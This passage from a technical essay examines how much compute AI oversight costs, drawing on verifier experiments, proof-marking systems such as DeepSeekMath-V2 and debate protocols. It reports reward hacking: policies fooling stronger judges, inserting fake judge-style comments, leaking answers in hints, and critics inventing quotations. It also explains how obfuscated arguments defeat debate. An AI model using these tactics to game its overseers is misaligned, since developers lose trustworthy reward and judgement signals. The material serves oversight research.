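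Zhong and colleagues compared their system with a solver that thought for its usual length. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested giving the solver the verifier's compute instead. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, first answered each problem using up to 4,096 tokens, then checked the answers that a simple classifier selected and repaired them where necessary. On 500 MATH problems, this raised accuracy from 59.0% to 76.3%, using about 7,100 tokens per problem. Doubling the solver's limit to 8,192 tokens, with no checking, reached 76.0% using about 5,100 tokens per problem.

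Many of the first attempts had failed because they were cut off before finishing, so some of the verifier's gain came from completing them. Reviewing every answer also lowered accuracy on a set of common-sense questions, from 76.5% to 72.3%, because the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Dip and colleagues recommend setting the solver's budget first and adding checks afterwards.

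*BudgetVerify* (2026) applies the same idea to financial questions. A controller chooses between no check, a light check with revision, and a full check in which the verifier first solves the problem itself. With all six base models tested, the first selective checks produced large gains, and checks that used more compute produced less and less. The erosion argument relies on this pattern of diminishing returns. A verifier that used the same k for every answer would therefore waste much of its compute.

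### What a longer review adds

Unlike these experiments, *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolates the length of the review. Its verifier picks the better of two answers. For a mathematics or programming question, it first solves the problem itself and then compares the answers with its own. For a conversation, it writes a list of weighted criteria and judges by those. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter version with limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens per judgement, using the same limit in training and testing. Average accuracy on three benchmarks of human and factual preferences rose clearly with the limit.

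For two 500-token answers, the largest possible k rises from about 0.5 to about 8 over that range. These ratios are much smaller than Christiano had in mind, and the curve was still rising towards the top of the range.

Reasoning also beat direct judgement with the same model and training data. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 81.2% on the three benchmarks when trained to reason first, and 77.4% when trained to name the better answer immediately. The gains were concentrated in technical subjects. On the benchmark that demands the most reasoning, the strongest version of RM-R1 scored 91.8% in mathematics and 74.1% in programming, where the best earlier models had scored 73% and 63%. The gain was smallest in conversation, where developers have no test program to use instead of a verifier. There RM-R1 scored 74.2%, about three points above the best discriminative verifier.

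A verifier that reasons for as long as the policy could also double the waiting time in training. Chen and colleagues suggest letting the policy start on its next batch while the verifier judges the previous one, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the compute.

### Side-by-side comparison in 2026

Later experiments used somewhat stronger models, and two found larger gains from checking. All of these models are well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

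Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, found that models are poor at marking their own answers one at a time. On one programming problem, the verifier gave full marks to 12 of 16 solutions, although only four were correct. They instead had the model compare solutions in pairs, scoring each out of ten. Their method first compares every solution with a few others, then uses later rounds to pair solutions with similar results, so the compute goes to the closest decisions.

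With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the system wrote 16 solutions and made up to 48 comparisons. If a comparison takes about as many tokens as a solution, k is about 3. Accuracy on hard programming problems rose from 40.2% for a single attempt to 63.9%. Accuracy on easy problems was 99.3%, which left almost no room for improvement. With an equal budget of 64 model calls, a smaller model averaged about 45% on programming tests when solutions were compared in pairs and 33% when each was marked separately. On 300 real software problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 26.3% for its first attempt to 33.3% by comparing proposed changes without running any code.

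Voting is a weaker alternative to a verifier in programming than in mathematics. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so there may be no most common answer to return. The same is true of most of the long, open-ended work that people would want an overseer to judge.

*FineVerify* (2026) reports steady gains from additional attempts by agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. The verifier splits each question into smaller ones and looks for evidence on each. Accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16. A method that had the model merge the candidate answers stopped improving after 12 attempts.

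Dividing a fixed compute budget between solving and checking still works best. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a system in which a verifier steers each step of the reasoning. With a budget of 36 units, the system usually did best with six to nine separate chains of reasoning and four to six candidates at each step. Giving the verifier's scores too much weight lowered accuracy, probably because it amplified errors in the scores.

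### Training against a verifier

At run time, an extra solution is useful even if nobody checks it, because it adds a vote. In training, an attempt that never receives a score teaches the policy nothing directly, so a developer without an answer key must spend compute on some kind of verdict. The developer then faces the trade-off between k and the judged share q again, and the equal-compute comparisons of solving and checking don't settle it.

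A good verifier may also be worth more in training than run-time tests suggest. Even a perfect verifier can't help if it only chooses among existing solutions and all of them are wrong, as Montgomery and colleagues point out. In training, a verifier can reward rare good answers until the policy gives them regularly. The developer also needs the verifier's compute only during training, whereas a system that checks at run time uses more for every question.

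But the policy can adapt to the verifier's mistakes. Choosing the best of n answers makes any particular answer at most n times as likely. Suppose the verifier overrates some pattern that the policy produces once in a million answers. A system that picks the best of 256 will return it at most once in about 3,900 questions. In a training run with 5.3 million attempts, like R1-Zero's, the policy would produce the pattern about five times by chance, and training would then reinforce it.

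Extra checks help against only some of these mistakes. Averaging 32 reviews cancels much of the random error in one review, but it can't remove a mistake that the verifier makes every time. Random errors also tend to cancel over many verdicts, like the lucky guesses in R1's training. This may partly explain why the inexpensive marker tested by Plesner and colleagues trained a model almost as well as the best one. Raising V therefore reduces the kind of error that matters less in training and leaves the kind that a policy can exploit.

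*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before judging with judges that don't, on tasks without checkable answers. The reasoning judges trained better policies, as measured by a separate, stronger judge. This advantage depended on the judges reasoning at sufficient length and having learned from the stronger judge's own reasoning. But with enough training under a reasoning judge, a policy built on the small Llama-3.1-8B found patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

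One precaution is to keep measuring the verifier's error rates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends estimating them again whenever the judged model changes, which in training happens at every step. It also warns against assuming that a majority of judges will converge on the truth.

Singh and colleagues trained one model to solve programming problems and compare solutions at the same time, so that the verifier always practised on the policy's latest work. They gave every method eight model outputs per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning used all eight for solutions, while their method used four for solutions and four for comparisons. The model trained on both tasks solved 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more problems at the first attempt, even though it had written half as many solutions during training.

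Test programs scored both the solutions and the comparisons, so that result doesn't show that the verifier could have trained the policy alone. Two failures arose even with the tests in place. A verifier rewarded for being roughly right learned to give every solution a middling mark, so the team rewarded only confident marks close to the truth. And when the verifier practised on pairs of wrong solutions, the policy could drift into writing empty programs, which were easy to mark accurately, so the team used only pairs with at least one correct solution. Both remedies require knowing which solutions are correct. Where no program can check this, as with the written proofs on which DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2, the developer has to find another way to keep the verifier's marks accurate.

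## Training runs in which scoring is expensive

A hint for solving a maths problem can't be checked against an answer key, even when the problem has one. The most direct way to test a hint is to give it to someone working on the problem and see whether they do better. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write hints and scored each list of hints this way, running a larger model more than a hundred times per list.

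### Scoring hints by trying them out

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, has 7.6 billion parameters. It wrote hints for Qwen2.5-32B, a model about four times as large whose weights stayed fixed during training. Labiad and colleagues wanted a method that works for models too large to train or available only through a company's online interface. They also wanted better exploration, because a model that attempts a hard problem many times tends to repeat much the same approach, and different hints can push it towards different ideas.

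For each problem, a training step had four stages:

1. The policy analysed the problem and listed up to ten hints. It did this eight times, producing eight lists.
2. For each list, the larger model made 128 attempts at the problem, divided evenly among the hints. With ten hints, each got 12 or 13 attempts.
3. A judge, which was the same 32-billion-parameter model with different instructions, compared each final answer with the known one and replied "correct" or "incorrect".
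4. A fixed rule turned the 128 verdicts into one reward, and training made the policy more likely to write lists like those with above-average rewards.

Labiad and colleagues tried two rules for rewarding a list of hints. The one that worked better used the success rate of the list's best hint, so a list whose best hint led to 3 right answers in 12 attempts earned 0.25. The other gave a list 1 if any of the 128 answers was right and 0 otherwise. By Ord's measure, the all-or-nothing reward conveys at most one bit, while the success rate conveys up to about four. The larger model writes roughly 100,000 tokens to produce that success rate.

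Scoring took so many attempts because success was rare on the training problems, which the larger model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts without hints. If a hint gives a 1% chance of success per attempt, 13 attempts will include a right answer only 12% of the time, and 128 attempts 72% of the time. With much less compute, the overseer could not tell whether a list was useful.

### Where 413 seconds go

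Eight lists with 128 attempts each make 1,024 answers per problem, and the judge has to mark every one. A training step covered 64 problems, or about 65,000 answers. Over 200 steps, the larger model wrote some 13 million answers, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote in its whole training, though R1-Zero's were much longer. Labiad and colleagues give the timing of a typical step:

| Part of the step | Seconds | Share |
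|---|---|---|
| Larger model tries out the hints | 300 | 73% |
| Judge marks the answers | 85 | 21% |
| Policy writes the hints | 18 | 4% |
| Training updates the policy | 10 | 2% |

Scoring took 385 seconds and the policy's own writing took 18, so k was about 21 in time.

Scoring a list of hints took much more compute than writing it. A list is about 1,080 tokens long, including the prompt. An answer is about 1,060 tokens long but comes from a model with more than four times as many parameters. One answer therefore takes about 4.2 times as much compute as one list, and 128 answers take about 540 times as much. If the system reads each prompt once and reuses that work for every answer, the figure falls to about 415. The judge's calls would raise it, but Labiad and colleagues don't give their length.

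The gap between 21 and roughly 500 probably comes from how the chips were used. A chip works far more efficiently on thousands of answers at once than on a few hundred lists, and the larger model may also have had more chips. A developer who reserves all the chips for the whole step pays for time, so 21 may be closer to the actual cost.

Every list was scored, so the judged share q was 1, and Christiano's formula gives a compute overhead of around 50,000%, compared with the 20% he allowed in his own example. The closest comparison is AlphaGo Zero's search, with a k of about 1,600. This overhead was practical for Labiad and colleagues because the policy was small and its outputs were short. At 413 seconds a step, the 200 steps took about 23 hours.

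Longer reasoning would raise k here. If the larger model wrote 50,000 tokens per answer instead of about 820, each score would take roughly 60 times as much compute, and the policy would still write the same short list.

But all this compute produces only a measurement, and the overseer never reads the hints, so it would have given an excellent reward to a hint that stated the answer. Labiad and colleagues therefore had a model search the trained policy's hints for leaked answers afterwards, and it flagged 0.44% of the hints, from 3% of the problems. Christiano's overseer was supposed to notice this kind of trick while judging.

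### What the trained hints achieved

Labiad and colleagues tested the policy on 1,000 problems that the larger model had failed in all 128 earlier attempts. The larger model still solved some of them in 128 new attempts, because a model with a very small chance of solving a problem can fail every attempt in one set and succeed in the next.

| Method | Right on a single attempt | At least one right in 128 attempts |
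|---|---|---|
| Larger model, no hints | 0.2% | 19.0% |
| Ten fixed hints for every problem | 0.3% | 22.6% |
| Hints from the untrained 7B model | 0.8% | 28.9% |
| Hints from an untrained 32B model | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| Hints from the trained 7B policy | 2.2% | 39.2% |
| 7B model trained to answer directly, no larger model | 16.3% | 24.7% |

The trained policy wrote better hints than an untrained model four times its size. Its hints were specific to their problems, since success fell to 23.9% when Labiad and colleagues gave each problem the hints for another. The hints also raised the success rate of Llama-3.3-70B, which had taken no part in the training, from 26.2% to 34.3%.

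In the last row of the table, a small model trained to answer the problems itself was right on a single attempt far more often than the larger model with the trained hints, and scoring it took one call to the judge per answer. The comparison favours the small model a little, because Labiad and colleagues chose test problems that the larger model fails. But the hint training, which needs more scoring, is worthwhile only for someone who can make many attempts and recognise the right answer among them.

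More scoring did not help either. When Labiad and colleagues continued one run to 900 steps, results levelled off after the first few hundred. Around step 750, the policy began writing lists so long that the system cut off about 60% of them, and the share of problems solved dropped to about 28%.

### Proofs and the models that mark them

When DeepSeek trained R1, it left out mathematical proofs because it had no dependable way to score them. It returned to them in late 2025 with *DeepSeekMath-V2*, in which Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which a program like Lean can't check. They argue that rewarding right final answers has reached its limits, and that models trained this way often accept a proof that contains an obvious flaw.

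The policy, called the proof generator, writes proofs. The overseer is a verifier, a language model that reads a proof without seeing a reference solution and lists the problems it finds. It gives a mark of 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one that is sound overall but has small errors or gaps, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw.

To train the verifier, DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and paid experts to mark a sample of them. If the expert's mark is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns

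1 − |s′ − s|

provided that it follows the required format. This reward has a loophole. A verifier that gives a bad proof 0 earns full reward even if the error it describes doesn't exist. People reading its comments would then have no reason to trust them, and a policy that tried to fix the supposed error would be wasting its time.

DeepSeek used analyses scored by experts to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the errors the verifier reports exist and justify its mark. The verifier's reward became the product of its format score, its accuracy and the meta-verifier's score, so an invented error could cancel the whole reward. The meta-verifier's average score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's marks. However, training had rewarded the verifier for scoring well with the meta-verifier, so a comparison by experts would have been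 better evidence that the analyses had improved.

Others have since used this idea. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a meta-verifier rewards a verifier for agreeing with an expert's analysis of the same proof. The trained verifier was run eight times on each held-out proof, and a proof was accepted only if all eight runs accepted it. This method judged the proofs better than a single prompt to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5.

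### Teaching the policy to mark itself

At first DeepSeek's policy was a poor judge of its own proofs. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find a flaw. DeepSeek made self-assessment part of the task. The policy now writes a proof followed by its own analysis and mark, and its reward is

R = 0.76 × (verifier's mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-mark) × (quality of the self-analysis)

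as long as the format is right. Accuracy is again one minus the difference between the two marks, and the quality score comes from meta-verification. The table works out the reward for a self-analysis of full quality.

| Verifier's mark | Policy's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A policy that can't find a valid proof gets some reward for reporting this and none for presenting an invalid proof as valid. The reward is highest when the policy finds and fixes the flaw itself, so training encourages it to check its work before it finishes.

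The policy also gains the overseer's skill more directly. In each round, DeepSeek trained the overseer, a verifier, first and then started the policy as a copy of it. After the final round, DeepSeek no longer needed a separate verifier, and one model both wrote and checked the proofs in the competition tests.

Wei Dai's policy was too small to contain its overseer, which was both a handicap and a protection. DeepSeek's policy does not have this limit. The method works because the policy can check a draft against the standard that will be used to score it. But if the verifier consistently misses some kind of error, the policy starts out missing it too, and is rewarded for its confidence in the faulty proof as if it had assessed itself accurately.

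Some of the evidence for self-assessment is circular for the same reason. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the policy revised its proofs up to seven times, stopping when it gave itself full marks. DeepSeek's own verifier scored the proofs. Scores rose with more revisions, and the proofs the policy rated highest scored well above its average.

### Keeping the verifier ahead

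As the policy improves, its mistakes become subtler, and a verifier trained on last month's proofs may miss them. Experts can mark the new proofs, but this takes them longer as the problems get harder. DeepSeek automated the marking by using more compute per proof:

- The verifier analyses the proof n times, independently.
- Whenever an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier examines that analysis m times, and the report counts as valid if most of those checks confirm it.
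- If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest mark, the proof gets that mark. If no analysis turns up a real problem, it gets 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is thrown away.

The next verifier trains on these marks. In the last two rounds, the procedure completely replaced human marking, and DeepSeek reports that in spot checks the marks agreed well with those of experts.

This is Christiano's cycle applied to the overseer. Many slow checks produce a careful mark, and a new verifier learns to give the same mark after one reading. The slow procedure can use a very large k because DeepSeek needs it only to build a training set. The new verifier then scores the policy's millions of attempts during reinforcement learning.

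Repeating the analysis works well for errors that the verifier sometimes notices. If one analysis has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, 64 analyses have a 96% chance that at least one will. Work with a flaw that the verifier never notices gets full marks, and the next verifier learns from that score to accept the flaw.

### One check in training, 64 in the competition

Shao and colleagues don't say how many times the verifier read each proof while the policy was training. The reward formula contains one score for the proof and one for the quality of the self-analysis. If each came from a single verifier run, and a run takes about as many tokens as writing a proof, k was about 2. It may well have been lower, since the policy can use up to 128,000 tokens on one attempt.

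DeepSeek used far more proofs and checks for the competition problems. It began with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof 64 times. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses from the checks and had the model write 512 improved proofs. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping if a proof passed all 64 checks. If every revised proof also got 64 checks, a full search on one problem would involve about 8,000 proofs and half a million checks.

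DeepSeek's experts graded the best proofs. The model earned gold-medal scores on the 2025 IMO, where it solved five of the six problems, and on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved four of the six and part of a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

The search explains a good part of this. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested the same model without the search, using Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. The model scored 57.9% on a set of olympiad-style proof problems, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro itself. They also ran DeepSeek's search with their own model, which has only 4 billion parameters. The search raised its score on those problems from 40% to 54% and used 17 times as many tokens.

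### A judge with an eighth of the hardware

Nvidia's training run for the 2026 IMO shows how much computing a model that marks proofs uses. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*) largely copied DeepSeek's reward but dropped the part for self-assessment. They trained a version of the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, assigning 128 machines to writing proofs, 128 to updating the policy and 16 to judging. If all the machines were equally busy, judging used an eighth as much hardware time as writing the proofs, and 6% of the total.

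So scoring did not use more compute than the policy here, even on hard problems with no reference answer. This is probably because the policy can use up to 131,072 tokens per attempt, including abandoned approaches, while a judge has to follow only the finished argument. The judge in *Dockerless* was also much faster than the coding agents it scored, although it explored the program's files in several steps before giving a score.

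A judge that uses this little compute is far from an overseer that outthinks the policy. If Nvidia's 16 machines covered one check per proof, running 64 checks on every proof, as DeepSeek did in competition, would take about 1,000 machines, four times as many as writing proofs and updating the model took combined. Training still improved the results. On 30 difficult problems, a jury of models from three other companies gave the full search system 162 points out of 210 with the original model and 180 with the trained one.

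Developers have mostly avoided careful judging when it would have cost more than training the policy. Plesner and colleagues trained their largest policy in about 24 GPU-hours, which cost about $48 at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek used for R1. The inexpensive marker they favoured, running on its own chip, would take about 14 GPU-hours to mark the 96,000 answers in a training run. Marking them with Claude Opus 4.6, one of their reference judges, would have cost about $12,800 at the prices they recorded.

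A judge can also be too slow to use in training. Qu and colleagues considered several models for marking their small policy's proofs against a list of criteria, and chose GPT-OSS-20B because a slow judge would delay both the writing of proofs and the updating of the policy. They lost very little accuracy by choosing it. On a seven-point scale, its marks differed from their reference judge's by 1.19 points on average, compared with 1.16 for a model six times the size. Changing the judge's instructions made a bigger difference than changing the model.

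Qu and colleagues' policy also learned a good deal without any judge. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it to imitate 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, which nearly doubled its score on the olympiad-style problems, from 20.4% to 39.5%. Reinforcement learning then added only half a point on those problems, though it added about 12 on a second set. So a small model can learn much of what an expensive overseer taught a larger one by imitating the larger model's output, without using the overseer again.

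### Errors that no number of checks caught

In the competition, Nvidia ran 16 checks on each proof, eight by each of two differently trained versions of its model, and accepted a proof only if all 16 gave it full marks. Moshkov and colleagues later compared several such rules against the outside jury's marks on 300 proofs. They had chosen many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the error rates would differ on a more typical set.

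| Rule for accepting a proof | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 checks, best single model | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| 16 of 16, two models | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 24 of 24, three models | 1.1% | 82.9% |
| 14 of 16, two models | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16, two models | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Going from 8 checks to 16 helped because the added checks used a second model that made different mistakes. It rejected six of the eight flawed proofs that the first had accepted. Eight more checks by a third, more lenient model removed two correct proofs and no flawed ones.

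The strict rule works well for a search, which can continue after rejecting a good proof. It would work much less well for training, because the policy would get no reward for four out of five correct proofs. A developer who relaxes the rule to 12 of 16 rewards a quarter of the flawed proofs, and training would reinforce whatever those flawed proofs have in common.

One proof passed all 24 checks even though a counterexample refuted its conclusion. The outside jury caught that error but missed others. Nvidia's system scored 30 out of 42 at the IMO, just above the gold-medal threshold of 29, but its own verifier and the jury had both put the total at about 32. Both gave too much credit to its proofs of problems 3 and 6, which the official markers gave one point out of seven each. The jury used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so even judges trained by different companies made the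 same mistake.

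## Debate: oversight with a cheap judge

Some of the errors in Nvidia's proofs got past every checker. A second model rewarded for finding errors might catch more of them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two copies of a model to argue before a judge weaker than either. The scheme relies on the debaters being evenly matched and doesn't require the judge to outthink the policy, so it doesn't need the lead in compute that long reasoning erodes.

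### One disagreement at a time

The basic game is zero-sum. Both models see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose two models debate where someone should go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can settle the point about the passport without comparing every destination. Irving and colleagues describe the full case for an answer as a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, and a debate as one path through it. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as an amateur can guess which of two Go professionals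 is stronger by watching one game.

All of this assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an open empirical question. Their first test used a small network that recognised handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels with 59.4% accuracy. They then had two players take turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance. The same network, acting as judge, was right 88.9% of the time. Each player ran 10,000 simulations for every pixel it revealed, while the judge gave one verdict at the end, so the debaters did nearly all the computing.

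Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand Christiano's amplification, which requires a person to think of the right subquestions. In a debate, the opponent chooses which point to dispute and may choose one that no person would have thought of. The opponent can also have the same weights as the policy, which gives it a chance of recognising the source of a copied painting. After training, the developer can drop the debate and use the policy's answers directly.

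### How little the judge has to check

Computer scientists have studied how weak checkers can verify the work of strong machines since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. The verifier is usually modeled as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, it can solve the class of problems called P. If a prover gives it solutions to check, it can handle the class called NP. Irving and colleagues show that if it judges a debate between perfect players, it can handle PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long.

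Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose a model claims there are 173, and the judge asks it for separate counts for the numbers below 512 and the rest. The true counts are 97 and 75, so the model must give a false count for at least one half. The opponent identifies a false half, the model splits that half again, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and test whether that number is prime. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the debate would take 100 rounds, although the range contains more than 10³⁰ numbers.

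Single-prover proofs can be as powerful as debate, but the classic results apply only to tasks with an exact mathematical definition. They don't hold when some steps depend on human judgment, which nobody can write out as a formula. Debate still works in that case, which is the main reason to add a second prover.

### What an honest debater has to spend

The theorem about PSPACE lets both debaters use unlimited compute, and an honest debater might need it. For example, counting the primes with up to 100 binary digits takes far more work than asserting a wrong total. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) therefore designed "doubly efficient" debates, which limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

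Let T be the number of steps in a full solution that a person could check, and l the length of one question to a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in their protocol

- the honest debater's work grows as T × log T, not much faster than the work of solving the problem;
- the judge's work grows as l × log T;
- the number of human judgements is a constant that doesn't depend on T;
- the honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited compute.

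The policy writes out all T steps, the opponent names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In one puzzle from the 2018 amplification experiments, a permutation moves an item from place to place. If there are 64 moves, the policy lists the item's position after each one. If the opponent objects to move 41, the judge looks up where the permutation sends the item from its listed position after move 40. The table leaves out constant factors.

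| Steps in the solution (T) | Honest debater's work (T × log₂ T) | Judge's work per unit of question length (log₂ T) | Steps checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 384 | 6 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 10,240 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,048,576 | About 21 million | 20 | 1 |

From the first row to the last, the solution becomes 16,000 times longer, while the judge's work roughly triples. A slow overseer's work, by contrast, has to grow in step with the policy's.

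The protocol needs more human ratings when human judgements are uncertain. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a policy reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study, claiming that 75% of people would agree the study is flawed. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the policy wins if close to 75% of them agree that it is flawed. The number of ratings still doesn't depend on T, but it grows with the square of K, which measures how much the conclusion shifts when every judgement shifts slightly. With K = 1, the published settings require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step.

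A larger limitation is that T counts the steps of an argument that a person could check in full, and a reasoning model's chain of thought is often not such an argument. A policy that reaches an answer by a lucky guess would still have to write out the full argument for it. If that argument is much longer than the reasoning, both the policy and its opponent need more compute.

### Flaws that neither side can find

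A debater could avoid most of that writing by stating only the top level of an argument and filling in details on request, as in the prime-counting debate. But a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime when the number is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime. The dishonest one splits the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to say which. RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to factor such numbers, so the opponent loses the debate although it is right.

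Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and debaters produced it unprompted in early experiments with recursive debates. It makes debate depend on the compute ratio again, because refuting a lie may take vastly more compute than telling it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's job so that it doesn't have to find the flaw. The policy, now called the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its probability too high or too low, and the process repeats on that subclaim until a person can judge what is left. The prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error, but the prover earns it only if it identified the direction of the error correctly.

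In the example of the large number, suppose there are ten ranges and nobody knows which one contains the smaller factor. The estimator gives each range a 10% chance. Whichever range the prover picks probably contains no factors, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains little. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The estimator also assigns a probability to the main claim at the start, and the quick test lets it set that close to zero.

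An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subquestion correctly and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Even if a sixth of all studies were badly flawed, a majority would still support the drug. A long chain of deductions in which every step must hold is much less stable. In that case the protocol rejects the prover's argument even if it is correct, which makes the protocol less useful but still safe. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

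The theorem bounds the estimator's work by a fixed multiple of the prover's, but that multiple can be enormous. If the prover splits each claim into q subclaims, the bound grows with q × 2³ᵠ, because the estimator has to keep track of every combination of true and false subclaims. Going from three subclaims to ten raises the bound by a factor of about seven million. A trained estimator might need much less work than the bound allows, but the proof doesn't show that it would.

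### The price of an opponent

In a debate, the overseer is the opponent plus the judge, so k is their combined compute divided by the policy's. If the opponent reasons for as long as the policy and the judge uses a tenth as much compute, k is about 1.1. It stays there as answers get longer if both debaters have the same compute budget.

The table is based on the earlier training run of 10¹² tokens with 50,000-token answers. The last row assumes one judge that uses an eighth of the policy's compute, as Nvidia's did.

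| Overseer | k | Judged share q | Judgements | Overhead from judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow overseer | 200 | 0.1% | 20,000 | 20% |
| Opponent and cheap judge | 1.1 | 18% | 3.6 million | 20% |
| One cheap judge, no opponent | 0.125 | 100% | 20 million | 12.5% |

For the same money, debate gives the developer about 180 times as many verdicts as the slow overseer. It costs far more than a judge working alone, since judging every episode by debate would add 110% to the policy's compute. Debate is therefore a much cheaper way than the slow overseer to get a carefully considered judgement, if an evenly matched opponent's objections are as useful as thinking 200 times as much as the policy does. The complexity results give some reason to believe the objections are that useful when people can check the arguments step by step, but none when the arguments are obfuscated.

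Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, look for ways to do without the opponent. They doubt that developers can count on two models with equal abilities, one of which tells the truth. Earlier work had shown that a single prover is not enough for some tasks that involve human judgements. But Chen and colleagues prove that if the final result would stay the same with some fraction ε of the judgements wrong, the verifier needs only on the order of 1/ε judgements. For a contract review that tolerates 5% errors, that is on the order of 20 judgements, whether the review involves a thousand or a million. This tolerance for errors resembles the stability condition in prover-estimator debate, and a contract that one misplaced comma can ruin would not have it.

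### Training with a critic

Google DeepMind has tested debate as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model wrote a solution and then, under different instructions, a critique of it. The judge read both and voted eight times. If six votes went to the solution, the solution received a reward of 0.75 and the critique 0.25. The model reasoned privately before writing each one, so the judge had no long chains of thought to read. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key only to measure progress.

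Without a critic, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The policy had learned to add comments made to look as if they came from the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but keeping it steady matters more, because on a task without an answer key a developer couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

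Critics can fool the judge too. In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think players in debate training will probably learn to hack the judge unless designers restrict them. But the limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle flaw in detail, which is a loss if the flaw is deep inside a long argument.

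In another test, they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words. This judge was most accurate when the policy could also answer the critique, and was then nearly as accurate as the stronger judge in an ordinary debate. The extra argument partly made up for the judge's lack of reasoning, although the critic had begun inventing quotations from the solution.

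Debate also slowed learning, the other overhead in Christiano's formula. Only about half of each training batch taught the policy to solve problems, and Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles in balance. They don't report how much longer training took. If it took four times as many steps, the slowdown would add 300%, more than the opponent's tokens add in the table above. The judge also used a fair amount of compute. At the start of the run without a critic, it wrote about 3,000 words per vote, or roughly 32,000 tokens for eight votes, though it was a smaller model.

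### When a critique helps the judge

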